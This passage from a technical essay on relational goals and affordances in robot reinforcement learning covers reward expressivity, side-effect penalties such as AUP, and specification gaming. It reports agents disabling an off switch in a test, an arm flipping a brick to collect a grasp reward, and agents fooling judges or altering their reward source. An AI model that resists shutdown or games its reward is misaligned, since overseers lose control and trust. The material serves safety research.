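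With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the largest possible value is 10. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent could lose up to 9 of that, and if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, up to 1.8. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ omits the factor of one half in the earlier definition, so a floor on which the agent slips 2.5% of the time gives $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If the agent slips more than about 2.8% of the time, the bound exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing, as with a robot that drops one mug in ten. Real losses may be far smaller, because a plan that ignores occasional slips often still leads to the right place.

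A second theorem covers agents that learn their model from data and treat every action outside the affordances as impossible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is no more than

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the amount of data, $|\mathcal{AF}|$ is the number of affordances and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could turn out to be best. The first term in the brackets grows with the error in the intents. The second shrinks as the agent collects more data or considers fewer actions, so an agent with little experience can benefit from ignoring some of its options.

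Khetarpal and colleagues found this pattern in a 19-by-19-cell maze. When the agent had only 25 to 200 short recordings to learn from, it planned best with a moderately strict filter. A loose filter left it relying on poor estimates of unreliable actions, and a very strict one removed actions it needed. With more data, larger sets of affordances worked better. In another test, filtering made planning much faster, especially on grids more than 15 cells wide.

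They also trained networks on short steps to predict where a step would take an agent in a box divided by a wall, then tested them on a longer step. Some ordinary networks predicted that the agent would pass through the wall, and only one in five made a good prediction for a step away from it. All five networks with an affordance filter made reasonable predictions for steps away from the wall, and the filter ruled out steps into it. Their task was easier because they only had to learn how far a successful step goes.

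*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to longer behaviours, such as driving a taxi to a passenger. An intent can then cover the whole path as well as where it ends. For example, it could require a robot to pour slowly, which a photograph of a full glass can't express. Khetarpal and colleagues nevertheless expect most useful intents to concern the end of the behaviour. When the intents are wrong, the resulting error dominates the bounds, so a designer who adds affordances to a reward must specify the intents correctly as well as the reward.

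### Affordances as predictions

Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, don't sort actions into possible and impossible ones. They model an affordance as a behaviour together with a prediction of how well or badly it will go:

$$\big(V_c^{\tau}(s),\ (I, \beta, \tau)\big).$$

The second part describes the behaviour. $I$ is the set of states in which the robot can start it, $\tau$ is the policy it follows and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$. The first part is a general value function, which predicts the total of some quantity $c$, called the cumulant, while the robot follows $\tau$ from state $s$:

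$$V_c^{\tau}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[c_1 + \gamma_1 c_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 c_3 + \dots\big], \qquad \gamma_k = \gamma\,(1-\beta(s_k)).$$

If the cumulant is the reward, this is an ordinary value function. But the designer can choose any number that the robot can track as the cumulant. Suppose a robot is carrying a full mug of coffee to a table, will arrive in three steps and doesn't discount the future. If $c$ is the coffee spilled at each step and the robot expects to spill 1, 2 and 1 ml, the prediction is 4 ml. If $c$ is 1 for every step, the prediction is 3, the number of steps until it arrives. If $c$ is 1 for a successful delivery and 0 otherwise, the prediction is the probability of success.

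If a designer chose only the last two of these three predictions for the robot carrying the mug, it might arrive quickly but spill coffee on the way. Graves and colleagues list safety, comfort and the firmness of a grasp among the quantities a robot could predict. They describe robots that discover affordances for themselves as a possible "holy grail of robotics", but acknowledge that researchers have paid little attention to how a robot could discover the right cumulants. This is partly because people can usually choose them by hand.

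A prediction also doesn't make the robot act. Fixed rules can turn predictions into actions, an approach Graves and colleagues call Pavlovian control. They describe an experiment by Dalrymple and colleagues on cats with an injury to one side of the spinal cord. A program used the movements of the working hind leg to predict when the paralysed one needed electrical stimulation. The program learned the walking pattern within four steps, but the researchers had set walking as the goal.

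### SayCan

SayCan, a system built by researchers at Google and Everyday Robots, became a well-known example of this division of labour. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, wanted a kitchen robot to follow requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none or the robot can't use one. SayCan therefore gives every skill $k$ in the robot's repertoire a score,

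$$\text{score}(k) = p(\text{useful}_k \mid i)\; p(\text{success}_k \mid s),$$

where $i$ is the instruction and $s$ is the current state. The first factor is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step. The second is the affordance, which is the estimated chance that the robot can complete the skill from where it is now. Ahn and colleagues multiply them because they assume that a skill makes no progress if it fails. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the plan and scores all the skills again, until the best next step is "done".

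Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" a probability of 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the robot might have a 10% chance of picking one up and a 90% chance of finding one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with PaLM as its language model. Three people judged each plan, and a plan counted as correct if at least two thought it would fulfil the request. The table compares SayCan with a version that chose skills by the language model's score alone.

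| Instructions | Number | Correct plans with affordances | Correct plans without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, such as letting go of a can | 15 | 100% | 73% |
| Plainly worded tasks | 15 | 93% | 93% |
| Tasks with many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Tasks that depend on the current situation | 11 | 64% | 18% |
| All instructions, including kinds not listed | 101 | 84% | 67% |

Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that affordances nearly doubled performance, but the overall gain was much smaller. Affordances helped most when the right plan depended on what the robot had already done, for example if it was holding the can it had to put on the counter. There were only 11 such instructions, and the robot planned seven correctly with affordances and two without. Affordances made no difference when the request spelled out the task.

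A correct plan also didn't guarantee success. The robot carried out 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and 60% in a real one. The language model caused 65% of the errors, often by stopping too early, and the affordance estimates caused the other 35%. SayCan also struggled with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", where affordances can't help because the apple is as easy to pick up as the other snacks.

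Multiplying the two factors lets an affordance change what the person gets, as well as rule out impossible actions. Suppose someone asks for coffee, and the language model gives "bring the coffee" a probability of 0.6 and "bring the water" a probability of 0.3. If the robot has a 40% chance of successfully bringing the coffee and a 90% chance of successfully bringing the water, the scores are 0.24 and 0.27, and the person gets water. They might have preferred the robot to try for the coffee, or at least to explain the problem.

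Ahn and colleagues trained the estimates on judgements of outcomes, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the robot completed a skill and 0 if it didn't. Graves and colleagues would call this reward the cumulant. Someone first had to decide what counted as success for each skill.

### What came after SayCan

SayCan is now mainly of historical interest. Its language model received no visual input from the kitchen and no report of whether a skill had failed. A follow-up, Inner Monologue, gave the model this information as text, but both systems still considered only one skill at a time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares versions of both with planners that check whether the robot can complete a whole sequence of skills. On tasks where each step affects the space left for the next, the one-step planners often reached intermediate goals but rarely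 finished. For example, a robot could put a tray in the only place where it later has to put a mug.

Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 have replaced SayCan's approach in many robots. These models do not separately estimate whether each skill will work. What they have learned about affordances is mixed in with everything else they have learned, so it is harder to tell whether a failure came from misunderstanding the request or misjudging what the robot could do.

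Other robots still have a separate planner, but it can now use images of the scene. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the model that writes the plan also estimates its chance of success, and its prompt includes an instruction not to anchor that estimate on 0.8. In *LLM-GROP* (2025), a language model helps plan the task, while a separate network trained on simulated attempts predicts how likely the robot is to put an object in its place from each position where it could stand. *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025) reports that planners produced feasible plans more than 90% of the time after extra training. The robots completed the tasks more than 70% of the time, so they still failed at some tasks despite having feasible plans.

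Some recent planners also allow for the robot being wrong about its surroundings. RoVLaP, the system in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), assigns probabilities to things it can't see. If a bowl may be inside a cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first, so the plan works whether or not the bowl is there. In a simulated household, RoVLaP completed 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. The better of two other planners at each level completed 40.0%, 21.4% and 33.3%.

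*Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of stopping. The robot gathers visual evidence, then decides whether to keep planning, look further or halt because it can't fulfil the instruction. This partly solves the problem with the coffee and the water, since the robot doesn't have to do the next most feasible thing when it can't do what someone asked.

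### Practising what seems possible

Affordances can also help a robot decide what to practise before anyone has given it a task. Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *What Can I Do Here?*, developed a method for this called VAL, short for visuomotor affordance learning. It works as follows:

1. The robot starts with about 1,000 recordings of earlier attempts with drawers, pots and toys. One network learns to compress the camera images, and another learns which final scenes tend to follow from a given starting scene.
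2. The robot uses the same recordings to learn a policy that tries to reach any goal image.
3. In a new scene, the second network generates a possible outcome, such as the drawer in front of the robot standing open. The robot tries to reach it and earns the better reward only if the compressed image of the scene is close enough to the goal.
4. The robot uses these attempts to improve its policy and then practises with another outcome.

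Khazatsky and colleagues tested VAL on a real robot arm, using objects it had not seen before. The robot practised for less than five minutes, which was enough for ten attempts.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a shoe | 12.5% | 50% |
| Close a drawer | 25% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 62.5% | 100% |
| Place an object in a tray | 25% | 75% |
| Put a lid on a pot | 37.5% | 87.5% |

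Each figure is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests very few trials per task, but the improvement on all five tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier method, CCRIG, also practised with imagined goals but never exceeded 17% on any task. Its imagined outcomes were often blurry or left out the object, so the robot had little to aim for.

VAL comes closer than SayCan to letting affordances set the goal, because the robot picks its own targets during practice. These targets are pictures of final scenes, though, and people still influence which ones it picks. The earlier recordings all ended in an outcome that counted as success at some task, so the robot learned to imagine open drawers and covered pots. If the recordings had shown other outcomes, it might have practised those instead. In the tests, affordances determined what the robot was ready to do, and a person chose among these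 options by giving it a goal image.

### Keeping a learning robot away from accidents

Reinforcement learning requires a robot to try actions, some of which can cause damage, such as breaking a cup. Researchers have therefore used contextual affordances, which also depend on the robot's current condition, to rule out dangerous actions during training. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (Ardón, Pairet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cup that a robot could normally grasp but can't while it is holding a die in each hand.

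*Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* (Ye, Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) simulates a robot arm that has to clean a table that holds a cup and a sponge. The arm can move from cell to cell, pick things up, put them down and clean the cell it is over. It gets a reward of 1 for a clean table, −1 for reaching a failed state and −0.01 for every other step. While learning, it usually takes the action that currently looks best, but one time in ten it explores. During exploration, a filter blocks any action that it predicts will lead to a failed state. Ye and colleagues generated the filter's predictions artificially, with 90% accuracy, instead of training it.

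With the filter, the arm learned better on every size of table. On a table six cells long, it failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps without the filter, but reached an average reward of 0.75 with it. The experiment shows that the filter speeds up learning, but not how many cups it saves, because Ye and colleagues report only the average reward and not how often the arm failed. An average of 0.75 could mean that the arm always succeeded after 25 small penalties, or that it failed one time in eight and otherwise cleaned the table almost immediately.

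The filter also treats two different problems as one. An arm holding the cup can't clean because its gripper is full. An arm holding the sponge can clean the cell where the cup is standing, but Ye and colleagues exclude this because it would probably break the cup, which they don't want. The reward already penalized breaking the cup, and putting this preference in the filter as well means that the arm breaks fewer cups while learning. That would be an advantage outside a simulation, but it makes the filter part of the goal. Someone who wanted the same arm to crush old cups for recycling would have to change the filter, even though the arm, the cup and the table hadn't changed.

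## Whether a relational goal says anything that a goal over states cannot

Ye and colleagues could have used a filter or a penalty in the reward to keep their simulated arm from breaking the cup. Defenders of outcome goals can similarly argue that a reward can express any relational goal once the state includes the robot's body. This is true of relations that hold at a particular moment, but an affordance is a fact about what could happen, which is harder to express in a reward.

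### Putting the body into the state

Let $b$ be a description of the robot's body and $e$ a description of its surroundings. A relation between them is a rule $\varphi(b, e)$ that equals 1 when the relation holds and 0 when it doesn't. If the state is the pair $s = (b, e)$, the designer can set

$$R(s) = \varphi(b, e).$$

This reward depends only on the current state, so it is Markov. The same translation works for a hand's pose relative to an object or a spout's position above a cup, however complicated the rule is. A goal about the surroundings alone can also be written as a relation that ignores $b$.

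A goal over states cannot express some relational goals if the state leaves out the robot's body. Suppose a program judges success from a picture with the robot blanked out. A mug in the robot's grip then looks identical to a mug on an invisible shelf at the same height, so no reward computed from that picture can distinguish them. Defenders of outcome goals can fix this by including the robot in the picture, but they can then no longer claim that the goal is independent of the body.

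The argument also covers only the present moment. It doesn't cover whether the robot has used the same hand all day, which depends on the past, or whether a person could take the mug, which depends on something that may never happen.

### Two robots and a step

Even a state that includes the robot's body usually covers only what changes, such as its joint angles. Leg length stays the same throughout training, so a designer has little reason to record it. Leaving it out matters when someone gives the same goal to a different robot.

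Suppose one robot has legs 0.5 m long and another has legs 0.9 m long, and each should climb the steps it can manage and go around the others. If the robots had hips like people's, Warren's ratio of 0.88 would put the short robot's limit at 0.44 m. The designer could write this limit as a height, $h \le 0.44$ m, or as a ratio, $h/L \le 0.88$, where $h$ is the step height and $L$ is the leg length.

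| Step height | Short robot, limit in metres | Short robot, limit as a ratio | Tall robot, limit in metres | Tall robot, limit as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | Climb | Climb | Climb | Climb |
| 0.40 m | Climb | Climb | Climb | Climb |
| 0.60 m | Go around | Go around | Go around | Climb |
| 0.85 m | Go around | Go around | Go around | Go around |

The two rules give the same result for every step on the short robot, but on the tall robot they give different results for steps between 0.44 m and 0.79 m. If the tall robot follows the limit in metres, it only takes some unnecessary detours. Using the tall robot's 0.79 m limit on the short one would be worse, because it would send the short robot up a 0.6 m step, which is 1.2 times the length of its legs.

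The reduction argument still holds in this example. If the designer adds $L$ to the state, a reward given for climbing only when $h \le 0.88L$ is an ordinary Markov reward. The ratio is a better notation here because the designer can reuse it without working out a new number for each robot.

A relational goal is not always the better notation. Suppose the designer chose 0.44 m because everything higher than that in the house is furniture. A dining table 0.75 m high is only 0.83 times the tall robot's leg length, so the ratio would let the robot climb onto the table. Whether the fixed height or the ratio carries over correctly depends on why the designer wanted a limit, and we cannot infer that reason from the short robot's behaviour.

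A new body also changes what the robot's actions do. The same command might lift one robot onto a step and leave another at the bottom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is suitable in all of them, even if the environments have the same states and actions. Two robots with the same controls but different legs could be two such environments. However, the states in this theorem don't record which environment the robot is in. Including leg length $L$ in the state removes the difficulty, because a single reward function can then give different rewards for $L = 0.5$ m and $L = 0.9$ m.

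### Goals about whole ways of behaving

Abel and colleagues studied which tasks a Markov reward can express. One of their definitions of a task is a *set of acceptable policies*, in which the designer lists every acceptable way of behaving without ranking them. A reward expresses the set if all the policies in it earn the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

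Some sets have no such reward. The smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions. For example, a robot might carry trays back and forth between a kitchen and a dining room, picking up the tray in each room with either its left or right gripper. To spread the wear, the designer wants it to use one gripper in the kitchen and the other in the dining room, but doesn't care which gripper it uses in which room.

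Let $k_i$ be the reward for using gripper $i$ in the kitchen and $d_j$ the reward for using gripper $j$ in the dining room. A robot that starts in the kitchen and always follows the same policy earns

$$V_{ij} = k_i + \gamma d_j + \gamma^2 k_i + \gamma^3 d_j + \dots = \frac{k_i + \gamma d_j}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

Each room contributes its own term, whatever the robot does in the other room. It follows that

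$$V_{LR} + V_{RL} = V_{LL} + V_{RR}.$$

If the two acceptable policies are both worth 10, the two unacceptable ones must add up to 20. Neither can be worth more than 10, or the robot would prefer it, so both are worth exactly 10. The robot then has no reason to avoid wearing out one gripper, whatever the discount factor.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) avoids this problem by using two rewards and setting a minimum total for each. In the tray example, each use of the right gripper could earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, while using the left gripper earns 0 on both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that never uses its right gripper gets discounted totals of 0 and 0, and one that always uses it gets 10 and −10. A robot that uses it in only one room gets about 5 and −5. Minimums of 2 and −8 therefore allow the two acceptable policies, which use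 the right gripper in only one room, and rule out the other two.

The designer also has two simpler options. One is to add the last gripper used to the state and reward the robot for switching, as with the robot that had to set cups down on alternate sides. The other is to assign the right gripper to the kitchen. An ordinary reward can express that, although the robot then can't choose the arrangement that suits it better.

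Abel and colleagues also checked how often such problems arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so the experiment can't show how often they would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, which a designer could use when the environment is small and fully described.

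The result shows a limit of Markov rewards, but it gives relational goals no advantage, because a relation between a gripper and a tray at one moment can't express the rule about the two rooms either. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward captures this task, and it involves no object that the agent could grasp or climb.

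### Goals about what could be done

A doorway can be passable all day without anyone walking through it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a task *modal* if success depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. Their main example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, which a robot can follow without ever going back.

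They write a modal reward as

$$R^{\Diamond}(s, a, P),$$

where $P$ is the transition function, which describes what every action would do in every state. An ordinary reward $R(s, a)$ depends on $P$ only through the states that the robot actually reaches. Khetarpal and colleagues' affordances, the actions that fulfil a formal intent, also depend on $P$, so a reward for keeping one of them available would be modal.

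Suppose the two legged robots are on a terrace 0.6 m above a sunken garden, and both can jump down safely. The tall robot could climb back, but the short one would be stuck, so the instruction allows only the tall robot to jump. If the state records only where the robot is, both robots take the same action in the same state, and an ordinary reward must give them the same number. The modal reward gives them different numbers without including a term for their legs, because their legs affect what their actions do. In this respect it goes further than the ratio of 0.88, which is only shorthand for what such a robot can climb.

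Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that in any one environment with a known $P$, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the modal reward. The proof inserts the known $P$ and defines $R(s, a) = R^{\Diamond}(s, a, P)$. For the short robot, this reward could be a penalty for entering the garden. The theorem also shows that no single ordinary reward gives the same ranking as the modal reward in every possible environment, unless the modal task is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on $P$ never affects the ranking.

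The claim about all environments follows almost immediately from the definition of "vacuous", so the theorem alone shows little. The practical argument is more important. To write an ordinary reward for "always be able to return", the designer has to work out every state from which the robot could get back. Skalse and Abate point out that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they haven't described in advance.

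Defenders of outcome goals can reply by enlarging the state again. If it includes the length of the robot's legs and the depth of the garden, an ordinary reward can differ between the two robots. At the extreme, the state would include a complete description of what every action does everywhere, and even $R^{\Diamond}$ would be a function of it. This reply is formally correct, but computing the reward would then require determining from the description whether the robot could get back. The designer would still have written a goal about possibility, expressed as a function of a very large state.

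Modal goals also don't fit Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal as a set of preferences between histories. Two robots can observe and do the same things all day, one beside an unlocked door and the other beside a locked door that it never tries. Only the first robot could have left, but preferences between histories can't distinguish the two because their histories are identical.

Skalse and Abate suggest that modal goals may transfer better from a simulator to the real world. A robot that has learned only to avoid falling downstairs may walk along the edge of the top step, because in the simulator it never slips. If its goal is to avoid places from which it could quickly fall, small errors in the simulator matter less.

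They sketch a way to write such goals, which they call an affordance-based decision process. An affordance in their sense is a separate task, with its own reward $R_1$ and discount factor $\gamma_1$, that the agent could perform if it tried. For the robot near the stairs, the full reward could be

$$R^{\Diamond} = R(s, a, s') - V_1^*(s'),$$

where $R$ is the reward for its normal work and $V_1^*(s')$ is the most it could earn from the next state if it were trying to fall. Suppose a fall earns 1 point in this imagined task and $\gamma_1 = 0.7$. One step from the edge the robot could earn 1 point, so it loses 1 point of its actual reward. If it would need five steps to fall, it loses only $0.7^4$, or 0.24. Skalse and Abate outline an algorithm that would learn the normal work and the imagined task at the same time, but they didn't implement it.

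### Keeping states within reach

Researchers have tested related methods as a way of preventing side effects, which are unwanted changes that the designer's reward doesn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent makes other states harder to reach. The penalty is proportional to

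$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s'_t, x) - \rho(s_t, x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The reachability $\rho(s, x)$ is 1 if $s$ is the same state as $x$, and gets smaller the longer the agent would take to get from $s$ to $x$. In the simplest version, time doesn't matter and a state is either reachable or not. If an environment has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent's action makes three of them unreachable, then $d = 0.3$.

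In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a box blocks the agent's way through a small grid. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it sideways and can still move it back. The agent always took the shortest route without a penalty, and also with a simpler penalty for making the baseline impossible to restore exactly. Both routes received the maximum penalty, because even on the longer one the agent finishes on the other side of the box and can't get everything back as it was. With relative reachability, the agent learned to take the longer route, because a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

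The choice of baseline can ruin this result. In another test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would make every state that contained it unreachable. Eating the sushi also removes the affordance of eating it, so a robot that tries to preserve all affordances may stop people from using them.

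If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start, the agent leaves the sushi alone but may undo its own work. One agent collected a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke, then put the vase back because it would have broken without the agent's help. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step. They acknowledge that this comparison can fail when doing nothing is itself dangerous. A robot driver on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because doing nothing for a moment would crash the car.

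The exact method is also impractical outside small grids, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other state. An environment with 1,000 states has about a million such pairs, and a real kitchen has far more than 1,000 states.

### Keeping other rewards attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some extra reward functions and penalises it for changing how much of each it could earn. The agent doesn't try to earn these extra rewards. Its actual reward is

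$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)},$$

where $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most it could earn of extra reward $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two extra rewards and the agent could earn 10 of each if it did nothing now. An action that reduces one of these to 4 and leaves the other unchanged has a penalty of $\lambda \times 6/20$, or 0.2 with Turner and colleagues' usual setting of $\lambda = 0.67$.

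The extra rewards can be random. In five small grids, a version of AUP that planned ahead with 30 random rewards avoided every side effect, including trapping a box, bumping into a person and disabling its own off switch. As few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues think this works because an agent's abilities to earn different rewards tend to rise and fall together. A trapped box, for example, hinders any goal that involves moving it. An earlier version of relative reachability failed two of the five tests, though Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with AUP's baseline and treatment of increases.

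AUP penalises increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes more able to earn almost any reward, and a penalty for decreases alone wouldn't discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can discourage desirable changes. A robot that clears a blocked corridor for a resident also becomes able to go somewhere new, and AUP would penalise it for that.

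The version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment failed the off-switch test, in which the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With an extra reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and $\gamma = 0.996$, the agent can earn 250 if it disables the switch now, or 249 if it does nothing now and disables the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, even though the agent would shut down if it kept doing nothing. The planning version compares what happens several steps later, so it penalizes disabling the switch much more.

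Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single extra reward, from a network trained to compress each view of the game into one number. In the task with the most unpredictable changes, the agent earned 11% more reward than an agent trained without the AUP penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. On another task, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, and penalising the agent for changed cells worked much better. When they made the AUP penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

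*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the choice of $\lambda$ as an unsolved weakness of the original AUP method. A designer has no principled way to pick a value that meets a given safety target, and AUP doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the agent will cause harm.

In any one environment, $R_{\text{AUP}}$ is an ordinary reward over states and actions, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem. The designer doesn't have to write its values, because the program computes them from what the agent could do in that environment. The same formula can therefore produce different rewards for the robots with short and long legs.

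### Counting options

Relative reachability and AUP restrain an agent that already has another task. An agent can also pursue *empowerment*, which measures how much its actions could affect what it later senses, as its only goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it for a state $s$ as

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S'$ is what the agent senses afterwards. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the later observation reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose them. If every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent could reach.

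In one experiment, an agent could take five steps from any square in a 10-by-10 maze. Its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits at the worst position, where it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits at the best, where it could reach 46. Another experiment put a box in an open space. Empowerment was higher near the box if the agent could push it and sense where it was, but lower if the box was fixed and blocked the way. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, the box made no difference to empowerment.

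Like an affordance, empowerment depends on both the agent and its surroundings. Salge and colleagues emphasise that it allows comparisons between completely different bodies. In the sunken garden, for example, the tall robot has more empowerment than the short one because it can also reach the terrace.

However, empowerment depends only on how many options an agent has. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The vase breaks, but the agent could end up with as many reachable states as before, so a penalty for lost empowerment might not apply. An agent that maximises empowerment also won't go where it has few options, even if someone wants it there, so it would have no reason to take coffee to a person in a small room at the end of a corridor. If it plans far enough ahead to reach every square from every other, empowerment is the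 same everywhere and gives it no guidance.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version of empowerment in which a chosen "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. A designer could use this to exclude irrelevant options, but would first have to specify which options matter.

In these forms, all three methods measure what the agent itself could do. Turner and colleagues state that their SafeLife version doesn't model anyone else. Salge and colleagues report that when two agents share an environment, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing the other's. To keep a doorway passable for a resident, a robot would also need to model what the resident's actions would do.

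### Which goals are new

In the relational goal for handing over a mug, the positions of the robot's fingers and the handle are relations that hold in the present. Writing them as relations is convenient because the designer doesn't need new coordinates whenever the person moves. But a reward over a state that includes the robot's hand can express the same goal.

The requirement that nothing stops the person's hand is different because it concerns what would happen if they reached for the mug. ContactHandover replaced it with a condition on the present state by checking whether lines drawn outward from the contact points hit the gripper. This can work well in situations the designer has anticipated. But the mug would still pass the check if the gripper had jammed and the person couldn't pull the mug free. A robot that predicts what would happen when they pull could notice the problem even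 if the designer hadn't thought of jammed grippers. Relational goals add something new when they concern what would happen if someone acted, in settings the designer hasn't fully described.

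## Whether relational goals are misspecified less often

A goal that can express more isn't necessarily easier to specify correctly. Relational goals would make robots safer only if designers made fewer mistakes when writing them, or if robots exploited those mistakes less. There is little evidence for either. In the best-known case of a robot arm gaming its reward, one failure supports relational goals and another counts against them. No experiment seems to compare the two kinds of goal fairly.

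### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one. They first tried a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else. The arm learned nothing from this, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They then added smaller rewards for getting part of the way:

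- 0.125 when the point between the fingertips is close to the first brick
- 0.25 when the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table
- 1 when the bricks are stacked

The arm earned the reward for the most advanced of these stages at every step. An attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps.

Popov and colleagues call the middle stage "grasp". They used the brick's height to test whether the arm was holding it, because a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". This assumption failed while they were designing the rewards, because they had measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

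Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe the example differently in their 2020 article on specification gaming. They say the reward was for stacking and depended on the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick. The original paper doesn't say which point was wrong or mention a rule about touching, and it has a separate, larger reward for stacking. So in DeepMind's version the designers wanted an outcome and described it badly, whereas in the original paper they wanted a relation between the gripper and the brick and used a height as a proxy for it.

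The original case is good evidence for relational goals, since an arm that tips a brick over isn't holding it. But the designers could also have repaired the height condition without referring to the robot's fingers. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. *Learning by Playing* (2018) uses a simpler rule, in which the reward for lifting is highest when the object's lowest point is 7.5 cm above the table. Turning a brick over doesn't raise its lowest point, whichever face is down.

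Krakovna and colleagues warn that designers can easily forget one of the conditions that make up an outcome. A relation can require just as many conditions. To define "holding", a designer might require that fingers press on opposite sides of a brick, that the brick moves with them and that nothing else supports it.

They also attribute gaming to causes other than badly described outcomes. A helper reward can change which policy is best, a human judge can be fooled, and an agent may be able to alter the computer or the people that supply its reward. Designers also make assumptions without noticing, such as that only a held brick can be 3 cm above the table. Rewarding the hold itself removes that assumption but doesn't solve the other problems.

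### Holding on instead of stacking

Popov and colleagues describe another failure. The arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

Suppose the gap between the two rewards lasts $d$ steps and the arm earns nothing during it. If the attempt could go on forever, the two policies would be worth

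$$V_{\text{hold}} = \frac{0.25}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{stack}} = \frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma},$$

so holding is better whenever $\gamma^d < 0.25$. The paper doesn't give the discount factor $\gamma$ or the length of the gap. The table shows how long the gap would have to be for some common values of $\gamma$.

| Discount factor | Shortest gap for which holding is better |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14 steps (0.7 seconds) |
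| 0.95 | 28 steps (1.4 seconds) |
| 0.99 | 138 steps (6.9 seconds) |

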